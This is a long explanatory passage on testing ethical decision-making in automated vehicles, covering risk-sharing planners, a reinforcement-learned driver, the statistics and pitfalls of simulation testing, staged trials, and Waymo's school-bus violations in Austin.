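The researchers ran 683 CommonRoad scenarios seven times each. They used the egoistic setting once and each of the other two settings three times, varying how certain they assumed other road users were of what the vehicle would do. Compared with the egoistic setting, the collective setting lowered the risk cost for each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3% and raised the vehicle's own by 7.5% to 8.7%. These percentages have different starting points, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the change in total risk, but total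 risk was the same or lower with the collective setting.

The vehicle still traveled within 2% of the distance it covered with the egoistic setting in every type of scenario, and sometimes slightly farther. When other drivers could predict its movements well, it merged into a narrow gap that it otherwise avoided. At a T-junction, it waited for another car to pass before turning left, while the egoistic vehicle turned first.

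The altruistic setting did worst overall. It put the vehicle at much higher risk without consistently making others much safer than the collective setting did. At the T-junctions, it also shortened the distance traveled by up to 11% and left the vehicle closer on average to the nearest road user. These results suggest that giving a vehicle's own passengers less weight does not necessarily make it more ethical.

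The overall percentages mostly reflect behavior at T-junctions, because 547 of the 683 scenarios are variations on one. The rest are merges and a recorded US highway, so the study provides little evidence of how the planner would treat a cyclist or someone on a crosswalk. The other vehicles again followed fixed movements. The researchers also chose the levels of uncertainty, because models of what other drivers expect from an automated vehicle are still at an early stage. The results therefore assume that the vehicle knows how predictable it is to other drivers. A real vehicle would have to estimate this, and if it were wrong, it could pull into a gap in front of a driver who had not noticed it.

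### A driver trained on the same formula

In these planners, engineers write the formula into the software that compares paths. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, used it to train a driver called EthicAR. EthicAR learns by reinforcement learning, in which software tries out actions and adjusts its behavior according to a score. It earns reward for progress, appropriate speed and smooth driving. It also builds up an ethical cost, which combines Geisslinger's terms for total risk, equality and the worst-off, the last again defined on harm. Training maximizes the reward while trying to keep the accumulated cost D below a limit η:

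maximize J(π) subject to D(π) ≤ η,

where π is the driving policy, the rule that turns what the software observes into actions, and J(π) is its expected reward. When the cost exceeds the limit, the training procedure increases the penalty for it. Dangerous moments are rare in ordinary traffic, so the software also revisits the most informative experiences more often.

Li and Okhrin trained EthicAR on 1,300 recorded scenarios from Waymo's public data and tested it on 75 others. Training penalized risk to everyone in ethical mode and risk to only the vehicle itself in selfish mode. The baseline was a "standard" driver trained without a penalty for risk. The table shows the average risks in the test.

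| Cost limit | Mode | Risk to the vehicle | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Ethical | 0.029 | 0.071 |
| 0.6 | Selfish | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| 0.75 | Ethical | 0.031 | 0.088 |
| 0.75 | Selfish | 0.044 | 0.157 |
| 1.0 | Ethical | 0.031 | 0.099 |
| 1.0 | Selfish | 0.025 | 0.119 |
| None | Standard | 0.082 | 0.398 |

Other road users were safer in ethical mode at every limit. At the two stricter limits the vehicle was safer too, which Li and Okhrin take as evidence that protecting others also protects the vehicle. That may be true, but a driver trained only to protect itself should do so at least as well as one with other concerns, so it is more likely that the same limit was stricter in ethical mode. The ethical cost adds up three terms, one of which leaves out the probability of a collision, so the driver probably had to be more careful to stay under 0.6. Li and Okhrin also write that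 stricter limits reduced risk in both modes, but in selfish mode the risk to others rose from 0.119 to 0.157 before falling to 0.099.

Much of the improvement over the standard driver may have little to do with ethics. Li and Okhrin trained three versions of a simpler driver by the same method, changing only the penalty for risk. The risk to others was 0.398 with no penalty, 0.164 when the penalty covered only the vehicle's own risk, and 0.158 when it covered everyone's. Avoiding collisions to reduce the vehicle's own risk also protects the people it might have hit.

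The ethical mode did not make the ride less comfortable. Acceleration stayed within the usual comfort limits, and the selfish mode produced slightly stronger acceleration and some mildly uncomfortable jerks. Whether the ethical mode made trips slower is less clear. All the drivers earned similar rewards in training, which suggests that EthicAR did not just drive very slowly, but the results from the 75 test scenarios do not include travel times.

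In one test, a cyclist rode along a two-lane road with dense oncoming traffic. The standard driver tried to overtake and left an uncomfortably small gap, while EthicAR stayed behind. Few people would object to waiting when the other lane is full, so a harder test would be the case Suryana and colleagues put to their experts, where the opposite lane is empty but crossing into it is banned. In another test, the standard driver let an oncoming car turn left first, but came within 0.4 seconds of hitting it.

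### The same formula, different drivers

As with other learned drivers, testers have to infer from EthicAR's behavior how it trades the cyclist's risk against the passenger's. They cannot skip this step, because a driver given an ethical cost can still put others at greater risk than a selfish one. This happened with SACLag, which had the same ethical cost and limits as EthicAR but no memory of recent events. Its ethical version put others at greater risk than its selfish version at all three limits. At the strictest limit, the average risk to others was 0.213 for the ethical version and 0.158 for the selfish one.

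In simulation, the first version did not behave ethically, though a developer who looked only at its training objective would have called it ethical. Such tests are best at showing whether a vehicle conforms to the formula its developers chose, and whether a new version still does, at least in the scenarios tested.

Simulations are much less useful for judging the formula. A few lines of arithmetic reveal the leveling-down problem and the missing division, yet neither appears in the results of 2,000 simulations. If the formula rewards equal danger, a vehicle that spreads danger equally scores well. Simulations are even less useful for choosing between moral theories. Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, base their strategy for unavoidable harm on Ethical Valence Theory, in which road users have stronger or weaker claims on the vehicle. A simulation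 could confirm that their software and Geisslinger's each follow their own standard, but it could not show which standard is better.

### Whether the risk estimates are right

A vehicle can also apply a good formula to inaccurate risk estimates. Planners and testers usually use the same risk model, so its errors affect both the driving and the test score. If the model rates a close pass as safe, the planner will pass closely and the test will record a low risk.

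Geisslinger's planner predicts other people's movements with a neural network called WaleNet. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* used the same network and found that its predictions were often physically impossible and were overconfident, particularly about the first moments. The study replaced them with predictions from a simpler model that assumes constant speed and turning. An overconfident prediction puts a cyclist in too narrow a band of positions, so a path just outside the band looks safer than it is. Geisslinger and colleagues also accounted for uncertainty in WaleNet's predictions but not for errors in detecting road users or controlling the vehicle.

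EthicAR's estimates have other weaknesses. To save computing time, the software first checks whether the vehicle's outline will overlap with another road user's expected position. If not, it sets the collision probability to zero. A vehicle expected to pass a cyclist with ten centimeters to spare is therefore counted as imposing no risk, even though the cyclist may not ride as expected. The software also took the future movements of pedestrians and cyclists from the recordings, with some random noise added, instead of predicting them as a real vehicle would have to. The estimates are therefore least realistic for the people most likely to be hurt. Li and Okhrin name predicting these movements as the next improvement.

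Testers could check the planner's estimates by collecting every moment at which it put the chance of a collision at about 1%, continuing the simulation from each one many times with realistic variation in how people move, and counting the crashes. If 3% of the runs ended in a collision, the planner would be underestimating the danger by a factor of three. Testers should do this separately for cyclists, pedestrians and cars, because a planner that underestimates only the danger to cyclists will treat them unfairly even if its formula weighs everyone equally.

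### The ADC model in software

In calling for simulation tests, Dubljević proposed a different standard, the Agent-Deed-Consequence model, and in 2020 described it as well suited to implementation in AI. Its developers have since moved closer to software but have not published a simulated vehicle that runs on the model. Cecchini and Dubljević (2025) suggest separate ethical settings for driving style, rule compliance and risk, which correspond to agent, deed and consequence. In September 2026, Cecchini and colleagues proposed expressing good character through a vehicle's acceleration, braking and courtesy at intersections. They left turning the model into a guide for a vehicle's decisions to future research.

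The most concrete step is a paper by Daniel Shussett and Dubljević on automated city services. They express the model in deontic logic, a formal language for what someone ought to do or may do, according to NC State's *How to Make ‘Smart City’ Technologies Behave Ethically* (2025). In their example, a system that controls traffic lights should give priority to an ambulance with flashing lights, but not to a private car whose owner has added flashing lights to get through faster. Shussett says the next step is to simulate varied scenarios to check that the model works consistently and predictably. If it passes, real-world trials would follow.

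The logic can express that a real ambulance has priority, but it can't determine whether the lights belong to one. A planner would have to work with a probability, perhaps 90%, and decide whether that is enough to justify crossing a red light or mounting a curb. It would also need a threshold for how much extra risk to a pedestrian outweighs the ambulance's priority. The model still has no weights for this, and nobody can convert Pflanzer and colleagues' ratings of drivers into a percentage chance of injury.

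A developer could still build a first version from existing parts. Geisslinger's planner already has terms for comfort, which is close to driving style, and for risk, which covers consequences. Its responsibility term resembles the tag A− in Dubljević's scenario about attackers in a truck, since both make the vehicle give less weight to the safety of people who endanger others. The developer would have to add a penalty for the vehicle's own rule-breaking and correct the responsibility formula so that giving less weight to the attackers' safety never becomes a reason to hit them.

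Dubljević's two scenarios would make good first tests. With the stalled truck, testers could vary how far ahead the vehicle can see and record when it crosses the line. With the attackers, they could give the A− tag to an innocent driver in a small share of runs and measure how much danger the mistake adds. They should also run a utilitarian planner with the same record of the truck's behavior, to see whether that planner also blocks the road.

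## What a pass in simulation proves

Suppose an ethical planner drives through 2,000 simulated scenarios and never breaks its moral standard. How much that proves about the vehicle on a real road depends partly on arithmetic and partly on how the developer got the result.

### Three divided by the number of runs

If the software breaks its standard with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%:

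(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. Statisticians call the shortcut the rule of three. After 2,000 clean runs, the bound is 0.15%, or about one run in 667.

After 2,000 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.15%. If a fleet met situations like these a million times a year, 1,500 breaches a year would be compatible with that record. A single failure in the 2,000 runs would raise the bound to about 0.24%. Lowering it to one in a million would take 3 million clean runs. Li and Okhrin's 75 test scenarios would leave a bound of about 4% even if their driver had made no errors.

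The bound also holds only for situations like those sampled. The test of egoistic, altruistic and collective planners used 547 variations on one T-junction, which may be closer to one observation than to 547 if the question is about junctions in general.

### The same test, run again

In CARLA, an open-source simulator widely used in driving research, the same software often produces different results in the same scenario. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin ran 220 CARLA scenarios ten times each for *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*. The number of violations changed from run to run in 96 of them (43.6%). In one scenario, another car sometimes got ahead of the automated vehicle before cutting in, which caused a severe crash, and sometimes stayed behind, which caused a milder one.

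MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, gave varying results in only 3 of 1,000 scenarios. But those tests used different driving software and included no pedestrians or cyclists, so a developer could not simply move an ethics test to MetaDrive.

CARLA runs on a video game engine. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2021) explains that these engines run tasks in parallel for speed, and that the order of the tasks can change between runs. Under some conditions, the simulated road users strayed up to 59 cm from their average paths. The researchers consider 1 cm acceptable for city driving. Deviations stayed within that limit only when the load on the computer was kept at 75% or less and each run ended at the first collision. A deviation of 59 cm matters a great deal if the moral standard is how much room a vehicle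 should leave a cyclist.

The results from Osikowicz and colleagues are somewhat reassuring about pedestrians. The number of collisions with pedestrians hardly varied between runs, while the number with other vehicles varied much more. But the pedestrian number may have been steady only because the software rarely hit pedestrians.

Repeating each scenario makes intermittent failures easier to catch. If the software breaks its standard in 20% of replays, a single run misses the problem 80% of the time. Ten runs miss it about 11% of the time, and it takes 14 to get below 5%. New scenarios are still needed, because running 200 scenarios ten times each covers only 200 situations. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes another approach, which is to use two simulators and put more trust in the results on which they agree. This catches errors specific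 to one simulator but not errors that both share.

### A good score for hitting parked cars

Researchers usually rank driving software in CARLA by a driving score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for collisions and other violations. Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, found that software can score high even when it makes bad decisions about when to stop. They also ran one scenario five times with the same seed, the number that is supposed to fix the simulated traffic, and got two different outcomes, with scores of 53.7 and 32.2. The runs were identical until a collision.

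Their method is to change one measured feature of a scene in small steps. In one set of scenarios, two parked cars leave a gap that narrows in 12 steps from 3.64 meters to nothing. The test vehicle is 1.84 meters wide, and the researchers classed any gap under 2.30 meters as blocked, to allow for mirrors and a safety margin. Seven driving systems faced each width three times. For each system, the researchers estimated two curves:

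- **commitment**, the probability that the vehicle attempts the gap
- **competence**, the probability that it gets through without touching anything

The failure boundary is where a curve crosses one half. For TFv6, a learned driver, the boundaries were 2.82 meters for commitment and 2.84 meters for competence, so it mostly attempted the gaps it could manage. It stopped in all 12 runs with a blocked gap, but it also did not attempt the gap in 8 of the 24 runs where it had room to pass.

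SimLingo, another learned driver, never stopped at a blocked gap and hit the parked cars in all 12 runs. Its average driving score in those runs was 52.2, while the three systems that always stopped averaged between 37.8 and 40.6. Stopping lowers the score because the vehicle does not complete its route. Colliding does not always lead to a higher score, since BridgeDrive also drove into every blocked gap, once pushing a parked car 55 meters, and averaged only 36.1.

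Bulat and colleagues therefore propose a different measure:

decision accuracy = ½ × [P(clean pass, if passable) + P(stop, if blocked)].

A vehicle that always stops scores 0.5. Over the three sets of scenarios in which stopping was sometimes right, BridgeDrive scored 0.26 and TFv6 0.60, though their driving scores were close (71.8 and 75.5). A rule-based reference driver scored 0.74. Two of these sets involved turning left across oncoming traffic, and in 29 runs the gaps between cars were too short. The reference driver waited in 13 of those runs, TFv6 in 6, BridgeDrive in 3 and the other learned drivers in none.

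None of these systems had an explicit moral standard, and the line between "passable" and "blocked" is a convention. When the researchers varied their safety margins, the best and worst systems kept their ranks but the middle of the ranking changed. Still, the method would suit an ethics test well. Testers could vary the room for passing a cyclist and label each width "pass" or "wait" according to the planner's limit on risk. They could then check whether the vehicle waits when its standard requires it and, separately, whether it can carry out the passes it attempts.

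Developers should report the two halves of decision accuracy separately. The researchers also tested a warehouse robot before and after retraining. The fully retrained version went cleanly through every passable gap but no longer stopped at any blocked one. Its average decision accuracy still rose from 0.34 to 0.50. Between stacks of cartons that were not part of the retraining, the original robot stopped in all 15 blocked runs, while the retrained one hit something in every run. An update that makes a car less hesitant around cyclists could also make it fail to stop when it should, and a developer who looked only at the average would record an improvement.

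### Pedestrians who move like people

Simulated pedestrians usually follow simple scripts, such as crossing in a straight line at a steady speed. *HABIT* (Ramesh, Azer and Flohr, 2025) instead gave pedestrians in the CARLA simulator 4,730 recorded human movements, selected from about 30,000. These pedestrians hesitated, jaywalked and failed to yield. It then tested three leading research systems that had caused few or no collisions per kilometer on CARLA's public leaderboard.

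| Driving system | Collisions per km | Average chance of serious injury | Share of braking with nobody crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| InterFuser | 5.24 | 10.96% | 33% |
| BEVDriver | 7.19 | 12.35% | Not measured |
| TransFuser | 7.43 | 12.94% | 12% |

The chance of serious injury depends on the impact speed v, in meters per second:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(3.164 − 0.288v)).

This gives 15% at 5 m/s and 43% at 10 m/s. It has the same shape as the harm formula in Geisslinger's planner.

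Two further tests showed what was wrong with InterFuser. When every pedestrian stood still, it had almost no collisions, but 64% of its braking was unnecessary, and it once waited 12 seconds for someone who was not going to cross. When every pedestrian crossed from the left, it had 8.35 collisions per kilometer. It kept predicting that pedestrians would walk from right to left, which Ramesh and colleagues attribute to unbalanced training data. A planner that relied on these predictions would protect pedestrians crossing from the left less well.

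The collision rates are not estimates for real streets, because most of the recordings show everyday activities rather than people in traffic. The simulator also starts pedestrians moving as the vehicle approaches and steers them around walls and parked cars, but lets them walk into moving cars, when a real pedestrian would often step back. The results are still good evidence that a clean record with scripted pedestrians can be a poor guide to how a vehicle handles less predictable ones. Virtual reality experiments like the one at the Alcalá crosswalk could supply better recordings, because they capture what people do when a car is coming.

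### Perfect sensors

The CommonRoad scenarios used to test ethical planners give the software the exact position of every other road user, so the vehicle cannot mistake a child for a traffic cone. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this kind of simplification changes the result, by running 592 scenarios in both a simple simulator and a more detailed one, using two driving systems. CommonRoad was one of the simple simulators. The simple and detailed simulators gave the same pass-or-fail result in 78.5% of the scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for the other, and nearly all the matching results were passes.

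It is unclear whether the simple simulators more often missed failures or raised false alarms. Sorokin and colleagues write that missed failures were more common, but the precision and recall figures in the same paper imply the opposite. A separate check is more informative. The researchers reran a sample of scenarios that the vehicle had passed in a simple simulator, this time in the detailed one. The vehicle failed 20% of those with a pedestrian crossing its path and 16% of those with a lane change on a highway.

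In another test, a slower car cut in front of the vehicle. Six searches in the simple simulator, averaging about 610 runs each, found no failure that the detailed simulator confirmed. Searches in the detailed simulator found an average of 129 failures in about half as many runs.

These searches looked for dangerous scenarios, so the 16% and 20% do not apply to passes in ordinary traffic. In the highway test, a failure could also mean stopping more than 2 meters from the goal, which need not endanger anyone. The detailed simulators had more realistic physics as well as richer scenes, so the study cannot show how many of the differences came from sensing. But if even 16% of 2,000 passes were really failures, there would be 320 of them, and a bound of 0.15% on the failure rate would be far too low.

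### Software that has seen the test

The rule of three holds only if the developer finished the software before seeing the scenarios. Suppose a planner fails 20 of 2,000 runs, and the developer patches each failure and runs the same scenarios again without a failure. If the patches work only in those 20 scenes, the planner will still fail about 1% of new ones, nearly seven times the 0.15% upper bound that the clean record seems to support.

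Machine-learned driving systems can adapt to a test without anyone intending it, because developers keep the versions that score well. Bulat and colleagues cite Fail2Drive, a benchmark that pairs familiar routes with versions in which one factor is changed. The success rate of leading systems dropped by an average of 22.8% on the altered routes. Leaderboard systems also performed poorly on HABIT, which fits the same pattern.

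Public collections such as CommonRoad are useful for comparing planners, but a certification test needs scenarios that the developer has not seen. Once the developer has seen and repaired a failure, the scenarios that revealed it no longer qualify, so the tester has to draw new ones for the next version.

### Searching for rare conflicts

Random sampling is a poor way to find moral conflicts. If a certain conflict arises in one drive out of 10,000, a random sample of 2,000 drives has an 82% chance of not including it. Testers therefore have to create such cases on purpose, and Chance and colleagues count the ability to do so among the advantages of simulation.

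The price is that the raw failure rate no longer estimates the rate on the road. Suppose a tester runs 1,000 ordinary drives without a breach and 1,000 conflicts with 50 breaches. The raw rate is 2.5%. To estimate the rate in traffic, the tester has to weight each kind of drive by how often it occurs:

0.9999 × 0 + 0.0001 × 0.05 = 0.000005, or five breaches per million drives.

That figure is less certain than it looks. Even with no failures in 1,000 ordinary drives, the true failure rate on such drives could be as high as 0.3%, or about 3,000 per million, so most of the uncertainty comes from the ordinary drives. The frequency of conflicts may also be a guess. If conflicts occur in one drive out of 1,000, the estimate rises to 50 per million.

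A developer should publish the 5% failure rate alongside the weighted figure, because a cyclist caught in one of these conflicts faces that rate however rare the conflicts are.

Failure rates from automated searches, which keep altering scenarios to make them more dangerous, are even harder to interpret. In the *SimFusion* experiments, the same driving software failed in 20% of the pedestrian tests when the search used only the detailed simulator and in 60% when it used both simulators. The second search was better at finding failures, but neither percentage measures how often the software would fail in traffic.

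Recorded drives can provide the missing frequencies, but only for the places where they were recorded. Virginia Tech's *Researchers work to create the ultimate driver’s test for automated vehicles* (2026) quotes a researcher, Guo, who warns of selection bias because companies first deploy automated vehicles in safer environments. Scenarios drawn from those deployments would have the same bias.

### Which situations belong in an ethics test

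*Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* argues that sacrificial dilemmas are too contrived to be useful and should not inform engineering or policy. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles*, itself a study of dilemmas, recommends that researchers turn to more likely cases, such as how assertively a vehicle should drive in heavy traffic or whether it should speed for a seriously ill passenger.

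In *From Driverless Dilemmas to More Practical Common-Sense Tests for Automated Vehicles*, De Freitas, Censi and colleagues (2020) propose tests that, like dilemmas, reveal how a driver behaves in difficult situations, but that have realistic premises. They want to test for common sense, which Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *Driverless Dilemmas* reports as driving that is safe, predictable, reasonable, uniform, comfortable and explainable. "Uniform" means that the vehicle treats similar situations alike, and "explainable" means that people can understand why it acted as it did. The researchers think of good driving as a ranking of preferences, perhaps with safety first, traffic rules second and the flow of traffic third. A vehicle also has to be able to determine when to break a rule and by how much.

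Dubljević's stalled truck would be a good common-sense test, since most people can agree that waiting behind it all afternoon is unreasonable. Testers can also check uniformity by comparing related scenes, as Tang and colleagues did, without deciding which moral theory is right. But the six qualities do not determine how to divide risk. A vehicle could pass every cyclist smoothly, predictably and for an obvious reason, yet leave each one too little room. Requiring the vehicle to be "safe" does not settle how to divide the risk either, because moving away from the cyclist may bring it closer to an oncoming car.

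An ethics test therefore also needs everyday situations in which keeping one person safe means that another loses time or comfort or takes on a little risk. Such situations should probably make up most of the test, because a planner's moral standard affects them on every trip. Filters that select moral cases automatically could easily miss them. *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* proposes that a vehicle should start ethical deliberation only when every available action would endanger its passengers or someone else, or break a traffic rule. By that definition, the stalled truck poses no dilemma, because the vehicle can always wait.

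A few sacrificial dilemmas are still worth including when the moral standard gives a definite answer. If the standard requires the vehicle to ignore age, testers can swap a child for an adult and check whether the vehicle's behavior changes. They should start the simulation well before the emergency, because a test that begins two seconds before impact cannot show whether the vehicle had been driving carefully. They should count it as a success if the vehicle slows down early enough to avoid the dilemma.

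### Road users who cheat

Dubljević's case for simulation testing began with the problem of people who exploit the software, so an ethics test should include such people. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) found that people acting together could trick a simulated driving system into stopping in up to half the runs.

An unnecessary stop is usually a mild failure, and a moral standard may even require the vehicle to stop when the situation is unclear. It becomes serious if someone provoked it to trap the passengers or cause a crash behind them. Testers should therefore record what happens after the stop as well as whether the trick worked. They should also test for the opposite mistake. Software that has learned to treat odd behavior as a trick might fail to brake for a confused or frightened pedestrian, which would be much worse than stopping for a prankster.

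The rule of three cannot bound the risk from deliberate attacks, because attackers do not pick situations at random. An attacker who knows about a weakness could exploit it every time, even if ordinary traffic would expose it only once in a million drives. Testers also cannot weight attacks by how often they occur, because attacks will become more common if they succeed. The more useful result is the worst harm that a well-informed team managed to cause in a fixed time, and testers should report it separately from the failure rate in ordinary traffic.

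## Test tracks, staged trials and what followed on the road

A staged trial puts the whole vehicle through a situation that someone has arranged on a track, in a car park or on a street. Its cameras have to recognize real lights, including LEDs that flicker too fast for people to notice and can look dark in a single video frame. Its brakes take time to respond, and its tires grip less in the rain. A vehicle traveling at speed v stops in a distance of

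d = v·t + v² / (2μg),

where t is the delay before it brakes, μ is the friction between tire and road, and g is gravity. At 30 mph (13.4 m/s), a delay of 0.3 seconds uses up 4 meters. Braking then takes about 11 meters on a dry road (μ = 0.8) and 23 on a wet one (μ = 0.4). A planner that assumed dry tires could satisfy its limit on risk in simulation and exceed it in a shower.

Physical trials are slow and expensive, so there are few of them. By the rule of three, 20 runs without a failure are compatible with a failure rate as high as about 15%. Testers cannot use a real child as the obstacle, and foam dummies do not reproduce the way a child might hesitate or have a change of mind. Testers can also stage only the situations they have thought of.

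### Robots beside a hole

*Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes an early physical test of machine ethics that used small wheeled robots instead of cars. The robots moved in an arena with a danger zone representing a hole. One robot had a goal to reach and a rule to keep the others from harm. The other robots played humans and headed for the hole without detecting it.

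The rescuer's software included a simulator. About every half second, the rescuer simulated its possible actions, predicted how each would affect itself and the nearby "human" robot, and picked the best. When one robot was heading for the hole, the rescuer reliably left its route and got in the way. When two robots were heading for it, the rescuer often turned toward one, then the other, and reached neither in time. Both went into the hole in 14 of 33 runs.

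The rescuer had no memory of its last decision, so a slight movement by one of the others could reverse its choice. An ethical planner like Geisslinger's also chooses again at every time step, whereas people answering a written dilemma choose only once. If the planner kept switching between two acceptable paths, the vehicle could end up on neither. Giving a small bonus to the path already chosen would help, but too large a bonus would keep the vehicle from responding to new information.

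A good traffic simulation could have revealed the same problem. The trial was also less realistic than it sounds. Motion-tracking cameras supplied the robots' positions, so the rescuer did not have to find anyone with its own sensors.

### Ethical weights in a steering controller

At Stanford, Thornton, Pan and colleagues (2017), including the engineer Chris Gerdes, put moral considerations into the controller of a full-sized test car. *Incorporating Ethical Considerations Into Automated Vehicle Control* uses model predictive control, in which the software plans the next few seconds of steering, carries out the first step and then plans again. In general form, the controller

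minimizes w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ, subject to a set of constraints.

Each c is a cost, such as leaving the intended path or steering sharply, and each w is its weight. The researchers compared a constraint to a duty in deontological ethics, because no benefit elsewhere can justify breaking it. They compared a weighted cost to a consequence, which the controller can trade against others. They also suggested that a vehicle's role could help set the weights, so an ambulance might give some traffic rules less weight than a taxi does.

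In Dubljević's stalled-truck case, if the no-passing line is a constraint, the car waits behind the truck indefinitely. If crossing the line instead carries a penalty of 5 and each second of waiting a penalty of 0.1 (invented numbers), the car should cross once it expects to wait more than 50 seconds. Writing the line as a constraint is a moral decision, though the engineer may think of it as a technical one.

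Running the controller in a car showed that software with such weights can steer a real vehicle in real time. The test could not establish that the weights were right, and a car driving around an obstruction on a closed course endangers none of the people the weights are meant to protect.

### A driver dressed as a seat

Pedestrians' reactions to a driverless car are hard to test when the car is not yet allowed to drive itself. Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2016), also at Stanford, solved this in *Ghost Driver* by hiding the driver in a car-seat costume. The car appeared empty to the 67 people who met it at a crosswalk or traffic circle. The researchers filmed them and then gave them questionnaires.

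People who noticed that the car had no driver mostly crossed without difficulty, except when it moved into the crosswalk just as they were about to step out. This agrees with the Alcalá crosswalk trials, where the way a car braked affected when people crossed. The finding also suggests that many pedestrians can manage without eye contact as long as the car's movements are clear.

Unlike volunteers in a headset, these pedestrians were on their way somewhere and had not agreed to be in an experiment. Their behavior is more natural as a result, but testing them without their agreement raises the question of consent and limits what researchers may do. For example, edging a car forward to see how a pedestrian reacts can frighten that person.

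Hidden-driver trials can also show how people treat a car they think is driving itself. *Defense Against the Dark Cars* (Moore, Currano and colleagues, 2020) collects cases from several field studies in which people deliberately obstructed or harassed such cars, and calls this behaviour "griefing", a term borrowed from gaming. The cases support Dubljević's expectation that people will exploit driverless cars, though most griefing is a nuisance rather than an attack.

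Because the hidden driver relies on human sight and judgment, the method tests people rather than software and cannot show whether an automated vehicle would have noticed the pedestrian.

### Two rules about school buses

The best-documented case of a staged session followed by driving on public roads concerns the Texas rule that drivers must stop for a school bus showing its stop signals. Hardly anyone disputes this rule, which protects children who may be crossing. Waymo's vehicles began breaking it in Austin in the fall of 2025.

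The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, opened an investigation in October 2025 after a media report that a Waymo vehicle had passed a stopped school bus in Atlanta on September 22 (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*). Waymo later gave its explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had a feature to keep vehicles from getting in the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. The software classified some vehicles that were waiting for a bus as impeding it or another priority vehicle, and they drove on to clear the way.

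The feature already existed, but the behavior appeared only after a software release dated August 20, which changed how the vehicles predicted other road users' intentions. The new predictions brought two sensible rules into conflict, and the vehicles started breaking one of them without anyone having to change either rule. A moral standard with many terms has more such conflicts, so passing an ethics test with one release is weak evidence that a vehicle will pass with the next.

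Waymo's engineers identified the problem in October and wrote a fix. The company reported that it validated the fix and installed it on all affected vehicles between November 5 and 17.

In Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter of November 20, the school district's lawyers counted 19 illegal passes of school buses since the start of the school year. Five occurred after Waymo assured the district in a letter of November 5 that updates were in place. In one, a vehicle drove past the bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3:00 to 7:00 in the afternoon on school days.

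Some of those five vehicles may not have received the fix yet, because the rollout was still under way. But Waymo attributed only 12 citations to the behavior it had diagnosed, while the district counted 19. The difference may include passes with other causes, which the fix would not have prevented, or the two counts may have used different definitions.

Four days later, NHTSA asked Waymo whether it would pause service, whether it had a fix and whether it planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo agreed to a recall but declined to suspend service, and said it believed its vehicles now handled school buses better than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). It filed the recall on December 10. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, which needed no new repair because they already had the November software.

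### Seven buses in a car park

In early December, the district offered Waymo its buses and a parking lot. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that Waymo brought two cars and the district supplied seven buses from different manufacturers for a four-hour session. Kris Hafezizadeh, the district's transportation director, said his staff did everything Waymo asked. "The unfortunate part is, after that, they had another two or three violations," he added. By mid-January the district had counted 24 violations.

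The car park session may have been meant to gather data for a later software update rather than to give the vehicles a pass or fail. Hafezizadeh described it as a chance to test the software further. Waymo told The Independent that it was a "collaborative data collection of various light patterns and conditions", and the district's police told The Texas Tribune (2026) that the apparent goal was to improve how the vehicles recognize school bus signals. If so, violations on the road in the following weeks do not show that the session failed.

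A car park is a good place to collect such material. Buses from different manufacturers have different lights and stop arms, and cameras there record them with real glare and flicker. But the behavior in the recall arose after a vehicle had already started to yield, when its software misjudged whether the vehicle was in the way. To test the fix, the session had to include the traffic that led to this mistake, such as a bus waiting to pull out or another priority vehicle behind.

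The session was also too short to find a rare error. Suppose the fixed software still passed one bus in 1,000. If the two cars had made 100 independent approaches in the four hours, the chance of seeing even one illegal pass would have been

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

It would be better to run thousands of approaches in simulation, using sensor data from the car park to make the simulated lights realistic.

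### The wrong answer on East Oltorf Street

Both a person and software were involved when an automated vehicle passed a school bus that was loading students on January 12, 2026. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and makes recommendations but does not regulate, described the incident in a preliminary account on March 3, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

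At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped to pick up students on East Oltorf Street, which has two through-lanes in each direction and a turning lane. The bus's red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out. An empty Waymo vehicle coming the other way was the first to stop. Three cars then passed the bus on the far side of the street.

The Waymo vehicle sent a question to remote assistance, a service in which people elsewhere give information or advice to a driverless vehicle. The question was "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went by in the lane to the Waymo vehicle's right. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo vehicle drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended, and a car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody was hurt.

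The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that the passing cars prompted the question. This is plausible, since a driver who sees everyone else going may doubt that they have to wait. The NTSB's account gives the order of events but doesn't establish what caused the software's behavior.

The vehicle correctly stopped at first, when several human drivers did not, but bad advice then led it to pass. The November fix was meant to keep a vehicle from moving off in response to its own assessment that it was in the way, so the fix could have worked perfectly without preventing this pass.

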